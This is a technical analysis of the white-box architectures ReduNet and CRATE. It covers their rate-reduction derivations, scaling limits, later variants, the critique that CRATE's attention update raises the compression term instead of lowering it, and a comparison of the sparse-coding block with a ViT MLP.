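A one-dimensional signal with $T$ entries has $T$ circularly shifted copies. Placed side by side, they form a circulant matrix, in which each column is the previous one moved down by one place. Sums, products and inverses of circulant matrices are circulant, so $E$ and every $C_k$ are circulant too. Multiplying a signal by a circulant matrix is a circular convolution, which computes the same weighted sum around every position. The layer also maps shifted inputs to shifted outputs, so the same argument applies to the next layer. It also applies to images, with two-dimensional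 shifts and convolutions. The convolutional structure follows from treating all shifted copies as one class, whereas in an ordinary convolutional network the designer imposes it.

The $T$ shifted copies of a typical signal span all $T$ dimensions, so every class fills the whole space and there are no separate subspaces to find. Chan and colleagues first convolve each signal with $M$ filters, which gives $M$ channels and $TM$ entries. The copies of one signal now span at most $T$ of the $TM$ dimensions. But filtering is linear, so the copies of signals from other classes span the same $T$ dimensions.

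To separate them, Chan and colleagues add a nonlinear step that sets small or negative filter responses to zero. They also assume that each signal is a sparse combination of shifted copies of a few patterns characteristic of its class. No method can separate classes whose signals may be both shifted and superimposed arbitrarily, so a network that ignores all shifts has to rely on sparsity. Chan and colleagues call this a fundamental trade-off between invariance and sparsity. It explains why a network might need many channels and a thresholding step at the start, but not which filters to use. Most of the experiments use random filters, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that very little is known about when the sparse codes of different classes are separable.

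With $M$ channels, $E$ has $TM$ rows and columns. Its inverse makes every output channel depend on every input channel, as in a standard convolutional layer. Computing this inverse directly takes on the order of $T^3M^3$ operations. The discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites a signal as a sum of waves, makes every circulant matrix diagonal. The large inverse then splits into $T$ separate inverses of $M \times M$ matrices, one for each frequency, which take about $TM^3$ operations in total. For a 28 × 28 image with 75 channels, this means inverting 784 matrices with 75 rows each instead of one matrix with 58,800 rows.

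### Experiments on digits and small photographs

Chan and colleagues say they wanted to verify the design and were not aiming for the best possible accuracy. Most of their tests use MNIST's handwritten digits.

The test of shift invariance used a 25-layer network built from 100 images, ten per digit, with 75 random filters. It classified 84.0% of 100 new images correctly, and 83.8% when the test included shifted copies. With five filters, the figures were 68.0% and 61.9%. A similar 40-layer network for rotations classified 61.0% of new images correctly, both with and without rotated copies, although it classified all its training images correctly in every rotation tested. The invariance carried over to new images, but ten examples per digit were too few for good accuracy.

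One experiment tested the effect of backpropagation on a 30-layer ReduNet built from 500 images. The network's accuracy was first measured on all 10,000 MNIST test images. A final linear layer was then added, and the whole network was trained with cross-entropy, starting either from the constructed matrices or from random ones.

| Starting matrices | Backpropagation | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
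| Constructed from 500 images | None | 89.8% |
| Random | On all 60,000 training images | 93.2% |
| Constructed from 500 images | On all 60,000 training images | 97.8% |

The last two rows differ only in the starting point, and starting from the construction is clearly better. The fine-tuned network's eight-point gain over the first row is harder to attribute, because that network also used 120 times as many images and a different classifier. Fine-tuning also weakens the white-box claim because, as with LISTA, the trained matrices no longer equal the formulas that made each layer a gradient step.

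Preprocessing made a large difference. In other MNIST experiments with 5,000 training images, Chan and colleagues replaced the random filters with a scattering transform, a fixed set of wavelet filters designed to be insensitive to small shifts. The best network with this transform had 50 layers and reached 97.95% accuracy without backpropagation, compared with 90.61% for random filters that gave features of the same length. Both networks contain ReduNet layers, so the comparison doesn't show how much those layers add to the scattering transform.

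The paper gives no CIFAR-10 test accuracy for ReduNet; the 94.0% in the previous section is for the ResNet-18. Chan and colleagues built a 4,000-layer ReduNet from all 50,000 training images, after a scattering transform and a random projection to 128 dimensions, but compared it with the ResNet only on the value of the objective. That value was 46.1 to 46.4 for ReduNet in its better configurations and 48.6 for the ResNet.

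Even this comparison is uncertain, because the paper lists $\varepsilon^2 = 0.1$ for ReduNet and $\varepsilon^2 = 0.5$ for the ResNet. With ten equal classes in 128 dimensions, the largest possible rate reduction is about 51 for $\varepsilon^2 = 0.5$ and about 124 for $\varepsilon^2 = 0.1$. Both networks came close to the maximum if both scores were computed with 0.5, but ReduNet fell far short of it if its score was computed with 0.1.

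There is no ImageNet result for ReduNet, either in the original paper or in the two later variants described below.

### Why ReduNet did not scale

The construction has to invert $K+1$ matrices in every layer, and the computation needed for each inversion grows with the cube of the feature length. With 128 features and ten classes, the matrices in one layer contain about 180,000 numbers, so those in the 4,000-layer CIFAR-10 network contain about 721 million, more than the 632 million parameters of ViT-Huge. ReduNet would need to store only about half of these numbers, though, because the matrices are symmetric.

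A ReduNet for ImageNet-1K would be much larger, because every class needs its own matrix. Orthogonal subspaces for 1,000 classes require at least 1,000 dimensions, even if each subspace has only one. A single layer would then hold 1,001 matrices with at least a million entries each. The Fourier method reduces the computation in the convolutional version, but each class still needs its own set of filters.

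The number of layers is another problem, and the formulas suggest why it grows with the dataset. Since $\alpha$ is inversely proportional to $n$, each layer moves the features less when there are more training samples, unless the designer increases $\eta$ to compensate. With the CIFAR-10 settings above, $\alpha$ is 0.0256, and a layer can turn a feature by at most about 0.7 degrees. Chan and colleagues noticed the slow convergence and suggested accelerated gradient methods, which they left for future work.

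The matrices also depend entirely on how the training features spread, and the construction cannot correct them if the network classifies badly. Chan and colleagues expect the basic design to work when each class is already close to a linear subspace or a Gaussian, but they note that real image classes can be highly nonlinear or consist of several separate clusters.

The group acknowledged in 2023 that ReduNet was not competitive at scale, which is consistent with these limits. Yu and colleagues still valued it as a framework for understanding existing architectures.

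### Later variants

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) tried to repair one part of the design, the coding-rate formula, in *A Simple but Accurate Approximation for Multivariate Gaussian Rate-Distortion Function*. Even for Gaussian data, the formula is accurate only when the allowed error is small. If the allowed error equals the total variance, the true rate is zero because nothing needs to be stored, but the formula still gives a positive number.

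Adaptive Regularized ReduNet (AR-ReduNet) replaces the identity matrix $I$ in the rate formula with $aI$. It sets $a$ between 0 and 1 so that the rate reaches zero at the right point, and recomputes it for the whole set and for each class in every layer. For example, for a class that lies on one axis of the plane, with $\varepsilon^2 = 0.5$, the original formula gives 0.80 nats and the corrected formula gives 0.30, while the exact Gaussian rate is 0.35.

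Huang and colleagues compared 1,000-layer versions of ReduNet and AR-ReduNet on MNIST, after reducing the images to their directions of greatest variance. AR-ReduNet was more accurate at the same $\varepsilon$. With 87 dimensions, AR-ReduNet at $\varepsilon^2 = 0.3$ also beat ReduNet at every value of $\varepsilon^2$ they tried, so the advantage doesn't come from a poor choice of $\varepsilon$ for ReduNet. They plot the gain but don't give figures for it. AR-ReduNet still needs all of ReduNet's matrix inverses, and it adds a search for each value of $a$.

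The same group later reduced the number of layers. In the plane example, slightly more than half of the gradient's squared length comes from the component along the vector itself, which rescaling removes. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Adaptive ReduNet via Hyperspherical Manifold Learning*, discard this component in advance and turn each vector by a controlled angle. On the small-image datasets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10, their objective settled after about 35 layers, versus about 1,000 for ReduNet, with comparable accuracy and about 1/29 of the layer storage. ReduNet kept its original step size in the comparison, so larger steps might have narrowed the gap.

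These variants keep the matrices that ReduNet computes from labelled data. Buchanan and colleagues propose a more radical change, keeping the form of the optimization step but learning its matrices by backpropagation, as LISTA does for sparse coding. CRATE does this, replacing the class matrices with learned subspaces.

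## CRATE's attention block as an approximate compression step

A CRATE layer is designed to raise the sparse rate reduction in two steps. The first step moves the tokens to lower the compression term $R^c$ and becomes the attention block. The second step handles the spread term $R$ and the sparsity penalty and becomes the sparse-coding block. This split is a design choice that Yu and colleagues describe as perhaps the simplest available. Because the first step ignores $R$, it can meet its objective merely by shrinking every token towards zero.

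### From the compression term to attention

Let $A_k = U_k^\top Z$ hold the coordinates of all $n$ tokens in the $k$-th subspace, which has $p$ dimensions, and let $\beta = p/(n\varepsilon^2)$. The compression term is then

$$R^c = \tfrac12\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\det(I + \beta A_k^\top A_k).$$

Five steps lead from here to attention.

Step 1 is an identity. Differentiating $R^c$ with respect to the tokens gives

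$$\nabla R^c = \beta\sum_{k=1}^{K} U_k A_k\,(I + \beta A_k^\top A_k)^{-1}.$$

As in ReduNet, this gradient is a residual from ridge regression, here the part of each token's coordinates that the tokens of the same image fail to reproduce. Its effect is easiest to see when the subspaces are perpendicular to one another. A descent step of size $\kappa$ then acts on each singular value $s$ of $A_k$ separately:

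$$s \leftarrow s\left(1 - \frac{\kappa\beta}{1 + \beta s^2}\right).$$

With $\beta = 1$ and $\kappa = 0.5$, a direction with $s = 0.1$ shrinks by half, while one with $s = 3$ shrinks by only 5%. The exact step therefore compresses the tokens mainly by shrinking the directions in which they barely spread.

The obstacle is the $K$ matrix inverses, one per subspace. ReduNet computes its inverses once, from the training set, but these depend on the tokens, so the network would have to recompute them for every image at every layer. Yu and colleagues call this intractable on large problems. The inverses can be made smaller, because $A_k(I + \beta A_k^\top A_k)^{-1}$ equals $(I + \beta A_kA_k^\top)^{-1}A_k$, which needs only a $p \times p$ inverse. For 196 tokens and $p = 64$, this version takes roughly 1.9 million multiplications per head, compared with about 4.9 million for the two large matrix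 products in ordinary attention. Despite the lower count, the inverses remain an obstacle because graphics processors handle them much less efficiently than matrix products, and training would have to backpropagate through them.

Step 2 is an approximation. The Neumann series expands an inverse as $(I + M)^{-1} = I - M + M^2 - \cdots$, much as $1/(1+x)$ expands as $1 - x + x^2 - \cdots$. Yu and colleagues keep only $I - M$, which gives

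$$\nabla R^c \approx \beta\sum_{k=1}^{K} U_kU_k^\top Z \;-\; \beta^2\sum_{k=1}^{K} U_k A_k\,(A_k^\top A_k).$$

The first sum pulls the tokens towards zero. The second counteracts this pull and contains the matrix $A_k^\top A_k$ of dot products between tokens, from which attention weights are computed.

The series converges only if $\beta s^2 < 1$ for every singular value. Beyond that limit, the truncated gradient points the wrong way. For $s = 3$, with the same constants as before, the exact step gives 2.85 and the truncated step gives 15. Buchanan and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the approximation is "only meaningful when $Z$ has a small norm", and suggest enforcing this with layer normalization. They also note that the approximation gets worse as the number of tokens grows, even if each token has a fixed length.

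The limit is a problem even in the idealized setting of the derivation, where Yu and colleagues assume that tokens have length one and lie close to nearly perpendicular subspaces. The textbook gives $\varepsilon^2 = p/n$ as the practical choice, which makes $\beta = 1$. Suppose that each token lies exactly in one of several perpendicular subspaces. The squared singular values then add up to $n$, and at most $n$ of them are nonzero, so the nonzero ones average at least one, and at least one direction is at or beyond the limit. Packing the tokens into fewer directions, which is the purpose of compression, makes the violation worse. A larger allowed error $\varepsilon$ would reduce $\beta$ and improve the approximation.

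Step 3 is a design choice. Yu and colleagues replace the raw dot products with their softmax:

$$A_k^\top A_k \;\longrightarrow\; \mathrm{softmax}(A_k^\top A_k),$$

taken over each column. They argue that a token should be compressed together with tokens from its own subspace, and that the softmax estimates which tokens those are. Buchanan and colleagues add a practical reason. With 196 identical tokens of length one, the raw dot products in a column add up to 196, whereas the softmax weights always add up to one. They justify the replacement as a different measure of similarity, the Nadaraya–Watson kernel, which statisticians use to predict a value from a weighted average of nearby examples.

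The replacement is more than a small numerical correction. Negating a token leaves $R^c$ unchanged, and in the raw second term a token and its negative likewise count equally as evidence for a direction. The softmax instead gives a low weight to a token pointing the opposite way.

The softmax also works best when tokens are large, but the Neumann approximation is accurate only when they are small. Dot products between tokens of length one lie between −1 and 1, so no softmax weight can be more than about 7.4 times another. Among 196 such tokens, none can receive more than 3.7% of the total weight, so the softmax gives only a very rough estimate of membership. Standard layer normalization gives a token with 384 entries a squared length of 384 before any learned rescaling. This sharpens the softmax but moves the tokens much further outside the range in which Step 2 is accurate.

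Step 4 is another approximation, $\sum_k U_kU_k^\top Z \approx Z$. It holds exactly if the subspaces are perpendicular and together fill the whole space, or if every token lies in one of several perpendicular subspaces. The sum counts directions shared by several subspaces more than once, and it drops any part of a token that is perpendicular to all of them.

Step 5 only gives the result a name. The second term, apart from one factor of $\beta$, is now multi-head subspace self-attention, or MSSA:

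$$\mathrm{MSSA}(Z) = \beta\sum_{k=1}^{K} U_k\,A_k\,\mathrm{softmax}(A_k^\top A_k), \qquad A_k = U_k^\top Z.$$

Each subspace corresponds to an attention head. The head computes the coordinates of every token in its subspace, averages them with weights that depend on similarity, and uses $U_k$ to map the averages back to full-length tokens. A standard transformer learns separate matrices for queries, keys, values and the output. MSSA uses $U_k^\top$ for the first three and $U_k$ for the output, although the trained networks learn a separate output matrix. With six heads of width 64 and tokens of length 384, the formula needs 147,456 parameters per layer, a quarter as many as standard attention.

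Sharing the matrix also restricts what a head can do. Two tokens always have the same score for each other before the softmax, and the score is high only if their coordinates are alike. An MSSA head therefore can't learn, as a standard head can, to make one kind of token attend to a different kind. Yu and colleagues note that Geoffrey Hinton suggested in 2021 that making the three matrices equal would be more sensible, and they say their derivation confirms this mathematically. The derivation shows that shared matrices follow from this particular objective, but whether they make a better network is an empirical question.

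### A second route, through denoising

Yu and colleagues also reach an attention-like formula without using the coding rate. They start from a single noisy token $x = z + \sigma w$, where $z$ comes from one of $K$ Gaussians, each confined to its own subspace, and $w$ is Gaussian noise. The estimate of $z$ with the smallest average squared error is the conditional mean, which Tweedie's formula expresses through the density $q$ of the noisy tokens:

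$$\mathbb{E}[z \mid x] = x + \sigma^2\,\nabla\log q(x).$$

The gradient points towards values of $x$ that are more probable, so the formula moves a noisy token back towards the places where tokens usually lie. This is an identity, and diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps, rely on it too. For a mixture of Gaussians, the gradient has a closed form. Yu and colleagues simplify it by assuming that the noise is small compared with the spread within each subspace, and that a combination of each Gaussian's frequency and volume is the same for all of them. The result is

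$$\mathbb{E}[z \mid x] \approx \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,U_kU_k^\top x, \qquad w = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\|U_1^\top x\|^2}{2\sigma^2},\dots,\frac{\|U_K^\top x\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The estimate projects the token onto every subspace and gives more weight to the projections that preserve more of its length. The softmax here is better justified than the one in Step 3 because it follows from the probability model, with $w_k$ approximating the probability that the token came from subspace $k$.

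But the denoiser's softmax weights subspaces for a single token, whereas the attention softmax weights tokens within a single subspace. With only one token, the attention softmax always gives a weight of one. Yu and colleagues note that, for one token and suitable constants, MSSA becomes the denoiser except for "one minor difference", which is that MSSA adds the heads without weighting them.

This difference can remove the denoising altogether. Suppose the subspaces are the two axes of the plane, the token is $x = (1, 0.1)$ and $\sigma = 0.3$. The denoiser gives the first axis a weight of 0.996 and returns about $(0.996, 0.0004)$, which almost eliminates the small second entry. The unweighted sum of the two projections returns the original token, $(1, 0.1)$. The denoising argument helps explain why projections and softmax weights occur together, but CRATE's attention block does not follow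 from it.

### The update derived and the update used

Substituting the approximate gradient into a descent step gives the first formula below. The second is the one in the architecture.

| | Update |
|---|---|
| Derived from the gradient | $Z \leftarrow (1-\kappa\beta)\,Z + \kappa\beta\,\mathrm{MSSA}(Z)$ |
| Used in CRATE | $Z \leftarrow Z + \mathrm{MSSA}(Z)$ |

Yu and colleagues present the second formula as the combination of the preceding steps and do not comment on the change. The textbook also gives both formulas, a few pages apart, without explaining the switch. The second has the advantage of matching the skip connection in a standard transformer, but no step size turns one into the other, because keeping all of $Z$ would require $\kappa\beta = 0$, which would also remove the attention term.

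With $\kappa\beta = \tfrac12$, the derived update is exactly half of the one CRATE uses, so both give each token the same direction but different lengths. The difference in length affects $R^c$ because longer tokens take more bits to store. The factor $1-\kappa\beta$ in the derived update comes from the gradient's first term, which pulls tokens towards zero, and CRATE omits this pull.

### The objection of Hu, Zou and Xu

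Hu, Zou and Xu (2024), in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, argue that this omission reverses the purpose of the step. They write $R^c$ as half the sum of the logarithms of the eigenvalues $\lambda$ of the matrices $I + \beta A_k^\top A_k$. These eigenvalues are never smaller than one, and compression should reduce them. Expanding each logarithm to second order gives

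$$\log\lambda \approx (\lambda - 1) - \tfrac12(\lambda - 1)^2.$$

Descent on the first term reduces $\lambda$, but descent on the second increases it because that term has a minus sign. CRATE's attention term comes from the second term alone, so a network that keeps it and drops the first term increases $R^c$ instead of decreasing it.

To test the argument, Hu and colleagues built a stack of 12 attention-only layers with orthonormal subspace bases. They used 196 tokens of length 384, six heads, a step size of one and $\beta = 1$, and drew the starting tokens from a Gaussian distribution. They computed $R^c$ before and after each layer, using that layer's subspaces both times, and found that it rose at every layer.

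They also repeated the experiment with other versions of the update. Exact gradient descent lowered $R^c$ across the layers, so the objective is not the problem. Descent on the second-order term alone raised $R^c$, with or without the softmax. Descent on the full second-order expansion, which restores the first term, also raised it.

This last result means that the missing first term cannot be the only problem, and the limit in Step 2 may explain why. If the starting entries had a variance of one, the squared singular values of each $A_k$ would range from roughly 36 to 484, far above the limit of one. With these constants, the truncated step multiplies each singular value by its own square, so the values would explode even with the first term in place.

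The experiment tests the attention operator alone, which limits what it can show about CRATE. The starting tokens have no subspace structure to recover, the subspaces are untrained, and there is no sparse-coding block. The full networks that Hu and colleagues train do include layer normalization before each operation, and they behave less simply.

### Working through one token

An example with one token and one subspace is enough to separate the effects of the different steps. The token has a single entry, $z = 0.5$, and the parameters are $\beta = 1$ and $\kappa = 0.5$. The compression term is $R^c = \tfrac12\ln(1 + z^2)$, which starts at 0.112.

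At $z = 0.5$, the exact gradient is $z/(1+z^2) = 0.4$, so the step gives $0.5 - 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.30$. The Neumann approximation replaces the gradient with $z(1 - z^2) = 0.375$. The softmax of a single number is always one, so $\mathrm{MSSA}(z) = z = 0.5$.

| Update | New $z$ | New $R^c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | 0.30 | 0.043 |
| Neumann approximation | 0.31 | 0.047 |
| Derived form, with softmax | 0.50 | 0.112 |
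| Form used, with step 0.5: $z + 0.5\,\mathrm{MSSA}(z)$ | 0.75 | 0.223 |
| Form used, with its full step: $z + \mathrm{MSSA}(z)$ | 1.00 | 0.347 |

The Neumann approximation causes little error here, because $\beta z^2 = 0.25$ is well below the limit. The softmax causes more, because it replaces the small correction $z^3$ with $z$. This exactly cancels the pull towards zero, so the derived form leaves the token where it was. Dropping the pull then leaves only the push outwards, and $R^c$ doubles or triples.

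### Several tokens and normalization

An example with only one token cannot show attention's main function, which is to mix tokens. It also cannot show the effect of normalization, since rescaling a single positive number to a fixed length always gives the same result.

Both effects appear in an example with two unit-length tokens 60 degrees apart in the plane. The plane is the only subspace, and $\beta = 1$. Each token's softmax weight is 0.62 on itself and 0.38 on the other token. The exact and derived updates below use $\kappa = 0.5$.

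| Update | Angle between the tokens | $R^c$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60° | 0.66 |
| Exact gradient | 51° | 0.44 |
| Derived form | 40° | 0.55 |
| Form used, $Z + \mathrm{MSSA}(Z)$ | 40° | 1.26 |
| Form used, then rescaled to length one | 40° | 0.61 |

The derived form now compresses, because averaging pulls the tokens towards each other. The form CRATE uses rotates them by the same angle but nearly doubles their length, and $R^c$ rises sharply. Rescaling the tokens to length one then brings $R^c$ below its starting value.

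Normalization can therefore reverse the conclusion, at least in this arrangement. The objection holds for the tokens as they leave the attention step but is less decisive for the rescaled tokens that the next block receives. Layer normalization differs somewhat from rescaling to length one, since it also subtracts the mean of each token's entries and then applies learned scales. We would need measurements on actual networks to tell which effect dominates.

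Hu and colleagues propose reversing the sign, so that the layer computes $Z - \mathrm{MSSA}(Z)$ when the step size and $\beta$ are both one. They call the resulting network CRATE-N, for "negative", and consider it more faithful to the objective. In the two-token example, CRATE-N lowers $R^c$ to 0.13, well below what the exact step achieves.

The reversed step lowers $R^c$ by removing the strong direction that the two tokens shared and keeping the weak one in which they differed. Their average drops to zero, and they end up pointing in opposite directions. The exact gradient mainly removes weak directions, so a lower $R^c$ is not enough to show that a step approximates the gradient.

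### Whether CRATE's designers have replied

There appears to be no published reply to the objection. Both versions of the CRATE paper date from 2023, before Hu and colleagues published their analysis. The 2026 textbook came out later, but its sections on CRATE and its variants repeat the original derivation without addressing the sign.

In the original paper, Yu and colleagues described their approximations as the simplest possible and invited others to examine and refine them. They also wrote that a network with a replaced part is still a white-box architecture, provided that the new part "maintains the same conceptual role". The attention block's role is to compress, so the sign matters a good deal by that standard.

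A theorem in the textbook comes closest to an answer, for updates of the form $Z + \eta\,\mathrm{MSSA}(Z)$. Buchanan and colleagues consider tokens that each lie mainly in one of several perpendicular subspaces, with some noise in the others. They modify the softmax by setting weights above a threshold $\tau > 1/2$ to $\tau$ and the rest to zero. They define the signal-to-noise ratio by comparing the part of the tokens inside their own subspace with the part outside it, and prove that each layer multiplies this ratio by $1 + \eta\tau$ with high probability if there are enough tokens and the noise is small enough. In experiments on simulated tokens, the unmodified softmax behaved similarly.

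So a plus sign can be right for denoising, but the theorem does not support the claim about $R^c$. At most one weight per token can exceed one half, and in this setting it is the token's weight for itself. Each token therefore adds a multiple of its own signal to itself, while its noise stays the same. The signal grows and nothing shrinks, so both the signal-to-noise ratio and $R^c$ increase.

Unlike in the example of two tokens in the plane, rescaling the tokens to their old length would not turn this rise in $R^c$ into a fall. The theorem assumes groups of equal size whose signal and noise spread evenly over the directions of each subspace. After rescaling, every subspace would hold about the same total squared length as before, spread just as evenly, so $R^c$ would return almost to its original value. In this model, the attention step makes the tokens cleaner but no more compressed as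 measured by $R^c$, from which Yu and colleagues derived the step.

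## The sparse-coding block and its enlargement in CRATE-alpha

Call the tokens that leave the attention block $Y$. The second half of a CRATE layer deals with the two terms of the sparse rate reduction that attention ignored, the sparsity penalty and the spread term $R$. It should replace $Y$ with tokens $Z$ that have a lower value of

$$\lambda\|Z\|_0 - R(Z),$$

which means fewer nonzero entries without a loss of spread.

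### From two terms to one ISTA step

A gradient step on the spread term $R$ would again need a matrix inverse for every image at every layer. Yu and colleagues avoid this by assuming a $d \times d$ dictionary $D$ with nearly perpendicular columns of length one, so that $D^\top D \approx I$, and looking for a sparse $Z$ with $Y = DZ$. An orthogonal matrix only rotates or reflects the tokens, so $R(Z) \approx R(DZ) = R(Y)$, and they drop the term.

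Under this argument, the sparse-coding step preserves $R$ but does not raise it. The attention step does not account for $R$ either, so no part of the layer is designed to increase the term that keeps tokens from collapsing. Whether trained networks keep $R$ high has to be measured, and Hu and colleagues later tracked the whole objective, including $R$, from layer to layer.

Taken literally, the new problem also leaves the layer nothing to choose. A square dictionary with independent columns allows exactly one $Z$ for each $Y$, whether or not it is sparse. Yu and colleagues therefore allow some reconstruction error, replace the count of nonzero entries with the sum of absolute values, and require every entry to be non-negative:

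$$\min_{Z \ge 0}\;\tfrac12\|Y - DZ\|_F^2 + \lambda\|Z\|_1 .$$

This is the sparse coding problem from LISTA with a sign constraint, known in statistics as the non-negative LASSO. The block takes a single ISTA step on it:

$$\mathrm{ISTA}(Y \mid D) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(Y + \eta D^\top(Y - DY) - \eta\lambda\big).$$

As in ordinary ISTA, the block first takes a gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce the reconstruction error, here $Y - DY$, and then applies a threshold of $\eta\lambda$. ReLU sets negative results to zero. The block uses $Y$ as its first guess for the code, whereas ordinary ISTA starts from zeros. Buchanan and colleagues call this a warm start, and it is possible only because a square dictionary gives codes of the same length as the tokens.

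With $D = I$ the reconstruction error is zero, so the step only applies the threshold. Suppose $\eta\lambda = 0.1$. The token $(0.5, 0.05)$ becomes $(0.4, 0)$, so the small entry disappears as intended. But the token $(0.5, -0.3)$ also becomes $(0.4, 0)$, although its second entry was not small. The two-sided thresholding in LISTA would have given $(0.4, -0.2)$.

In CRATE, setting negative entries to zero probably matters more than the threshold, which is only 0.01 at the default settings of $\eta = \lambda = 0.1$. If the entries follow a standard normal distribution, as they roughly do after layer normalization at the start of training, ReLU alone sets half of them to zero and the threshold adds another 0.4%. The ablations Yu and colleagues ran on CRATE-Base are consistent with this. ImageNet-1K accuracy was 70.8% with both $\lambda = 0.02$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, and 70.5% with $\lambda =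 0.5$.

They justify the sign constraint by interpreting each entry as how much the token uses a pattern, and by the constraint's success in earlier classification networks. In their longer paper, a version with two-sided thresholding reached 67.6%. But that version also used $\lambda = 10$, which made its threshold a hundred times higher, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sign constraint.

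### What the orthogonality assumption carries

The argument about $R$ depends on $D^\top D \approx I$. If $D$ stretches some directions and squeezes others, $R(Z)$ can differ substantially from $R(Y)$.

The sign constraint can lower $R$ even when the dictionary is orthogonal. One example has four tokens in the plane, $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, with $D = I$, $\varepsilon^2 = 0.5$ as in the earlier examples, and a negligible threshold. ReLU turns $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$ into zero vectors, and $R$ falls from 1.10 to 0.69.

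Orthogonality also determines how much one step can achieve. If $D$ is orthogonal, the formula simplifies to

$$\mathrm{ISTA}(Y \mid D) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((1-\eta)Y + \eta D^\top Y - \eta\lambda\big).$$

If the dictionary were truly orthogonal, a full step ($\eta = 1$) would solve the LASSO exactly. With $\eta = 0.1$, the expression inside the ReLU weights the old token nine times as heavily as the new code, so the CRATE block would do little more than set each token's negative entries to zero.

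Training does not enforce the assumption that $D$ is orthogonal. In the published code, $D$ is an ordinary weight matrix, initialised randomly and trained by backpropagation. The cross-entropy loss contains no penalty for non-orthogonality, and weight decay, the only other influence on $D$, shrinks its entries towards zero.

$D$ is not close to orthogonal at initialization either. Its entries start with a variance of $2/d$, so any two columns are nearly perpendicular, but the many small overlaps add up. By standard results on random matrices, the squared singular values of $D$ spread from about 0 to about 8, whereas those of an orthogonal matrix all equal one. The 2023 paper plots the overlaps between the learned subspaces $U_k$ but has no such plot for $D$.

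One ablation hints indirectly that trained dictionaries are far from orthogonal. Lowering the step size from 0.1 to 0.02 barely changed the accuracy of CRATE-Base (70.7%), but raising it to 0.5 cut the accuracy to 66.7%. The larger step would be safe with an orthogonal $D$ and would bring the output closer to the LASSO solution, but any step above 0.25 could overshoot if $D$ kept its initial spread. Accuracy may instead have dropped because the network works better when each layer changes the tokens less.

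### A stricter derivation

Yu and colleagues concede that their link between the objective and the LASSO was "high-level and heuristic". In an appendix they derive an alternative that keeps $R$. They replace $-R$ with a quadratic function that lies above it and touches it at $Y$, then minimize this simpler function together with the sparsity penalty. For this they assume that the tokens have length one and are perpendicular to one another. With $\alpha = d/(n\varepsilon^2)$, the result is

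$$Z = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\Big(1 + \frac{4}{9(1+\alpha)}\Big)D^\top Y - \frac{4\lambda}{9\alpha}\right).$$

The factor in front of $D^\top Y$ comes from $R$ and is greater than one, so it lengthens the tokens. CRATE's actual block has no counterpart to this factor. The dictionary enters only because rotating the tokens leaves $R$ unchanged. The derivation also works with $D = I$, so the objective allows a dictionary but does not require one.

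The assumption that tokens are perpendicular is strong. The tokens for two patches of the same blue sky would have to be perpendicular, just after an attention step meant to pull similar tokens together. Yu and colleagues expect the assumption to hold at initialization, because the projections are random then, and suggest a version for nearly perpendicular tokens as future work.

They also trained CRATE-Base with this block, and it reached 68.6%, compared with 70.8% for the heuristic version. The stricter formula has no skip connection and changes the tokens much more in one step, so the lower result is consistent with the drop at the larger step size.

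### The assembled layer beside a ViT block

With the normalization from the code in the longer paper, a complete layer is

$$Y = \mathrm{LN}(Z) + \mathrm{MSSA}(\mathrm{LN}(Z)), \qquad Z_{\text{next}} = \mathrm{ISTA}(\mathrm{LN}(Y) \mid D).$$

The table compares it with a ViT block at the Base size, which has 768-entry tokens and twelve heads. The counts include only the large matrices.

| Part | ViT block | CRATE layer |
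|---|---|---|
| Attention matrices | Query, key, value, output: 2.36 million | Shared $U_k$, output: 1.18 million |
| Second part | Two 768 × 3,072 matrices: 4.72 million | One 768 × 768 dictionary: 0.59 million |
| Nonlinear function in the second part | Acts on 3,072 entries | Acts on 768 entries |
| Skip connection in the second part | Around the MLP | Inside the ReLU |
| Total | 7.08 million | 1.77 million |

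The largest difference is in the second part, where the MLP has eight times as many parameters as the ISTA block and applies its nonlinear function to four times as many values.

*Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers* (2023) describes the ISTA block as similar to the MLP "but with a relocated skip connection". In a ViT, the old token bypasses the MLP. CRATE instead adds a correction to the old token and applies ReLU to the sum, so any negative entry in the token becomes zero unless the correction makes it positive.

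Normalization then changes the sparse output before the next layer uses it. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of each token's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so $(0.4, 0)$ becomes $(1, -1)$ before any learned rescaling. In a long token, all the zeros become the same negative number. The inactive entries can still be identified, but the next attention block receives vectors that are no longer sparse in the sense of the objective.

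The block's contribution depends on what replaces it. Removing the ISTA block lowered CRATE-Base's accuracy from 70.8% to 61.9% and raised the cross-entropy of a CRATE-based language model from 3.37 to 3.68. Removing the block also removes its ReLU, so these results don't show that losing the dictionary caused the worse performance.

A network may not need learned dictionaries, at least on small images. *Attention-Only White-Box Transformer via LeJEPA-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining* (2026) uses ADMM, another optimization algorithm, to derive a layer without one. Its Base model has 14.84 million parameters, compared with 21.92 million for CRATE. After the same pre-training without labels, a linear classifier on its features scored 95.25% on CIFAR-10 and 80.26% on CIFAR-100, compared with 96.01% and 81.04% for CRATE.

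Replacing the ISTA block with an ordinary MLP raises accuracy. Yu and colleagues pre-trained Small models with 8 × 8 patches on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned them on ImageNet-1K. With the MLP, accuracy rose from 74.2% to 79.2% in models with CRATE's attention and from 77.8% to 80.9% in models with standard attention. The extra parameters could explain much of these gains, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the ISTA block's form from that of its small size.

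### Parts taken from standard practice

The derivation gives the general form of the two blocks. A working image classifier needs several other parts, which CRATE takes over from the vision transformer or from ordinary training:

- Layer normalization has a partial justification, since the derivation assumes tokens of length one. That does not account for subtracting the mean or for the learned scales and offsets.
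- Position embeddings have no role in the objective. Shuffling the tokens of an image changes neither coding rate nor the number of nonzero entries.
- The class token counts as one more column of $Z$. Nothing in the sparse rate reduction asks it to gather information about the whole image.
- Cross-entropy training chooses $U_k$ and $D$ for their usefulness in predicting labels.
- Each layer has its own subspaces and dictionary. A fixed objective would not require this, although new subspaces make sense because multiplying by a dictionary changes the coordinates in which the old ones were defined.

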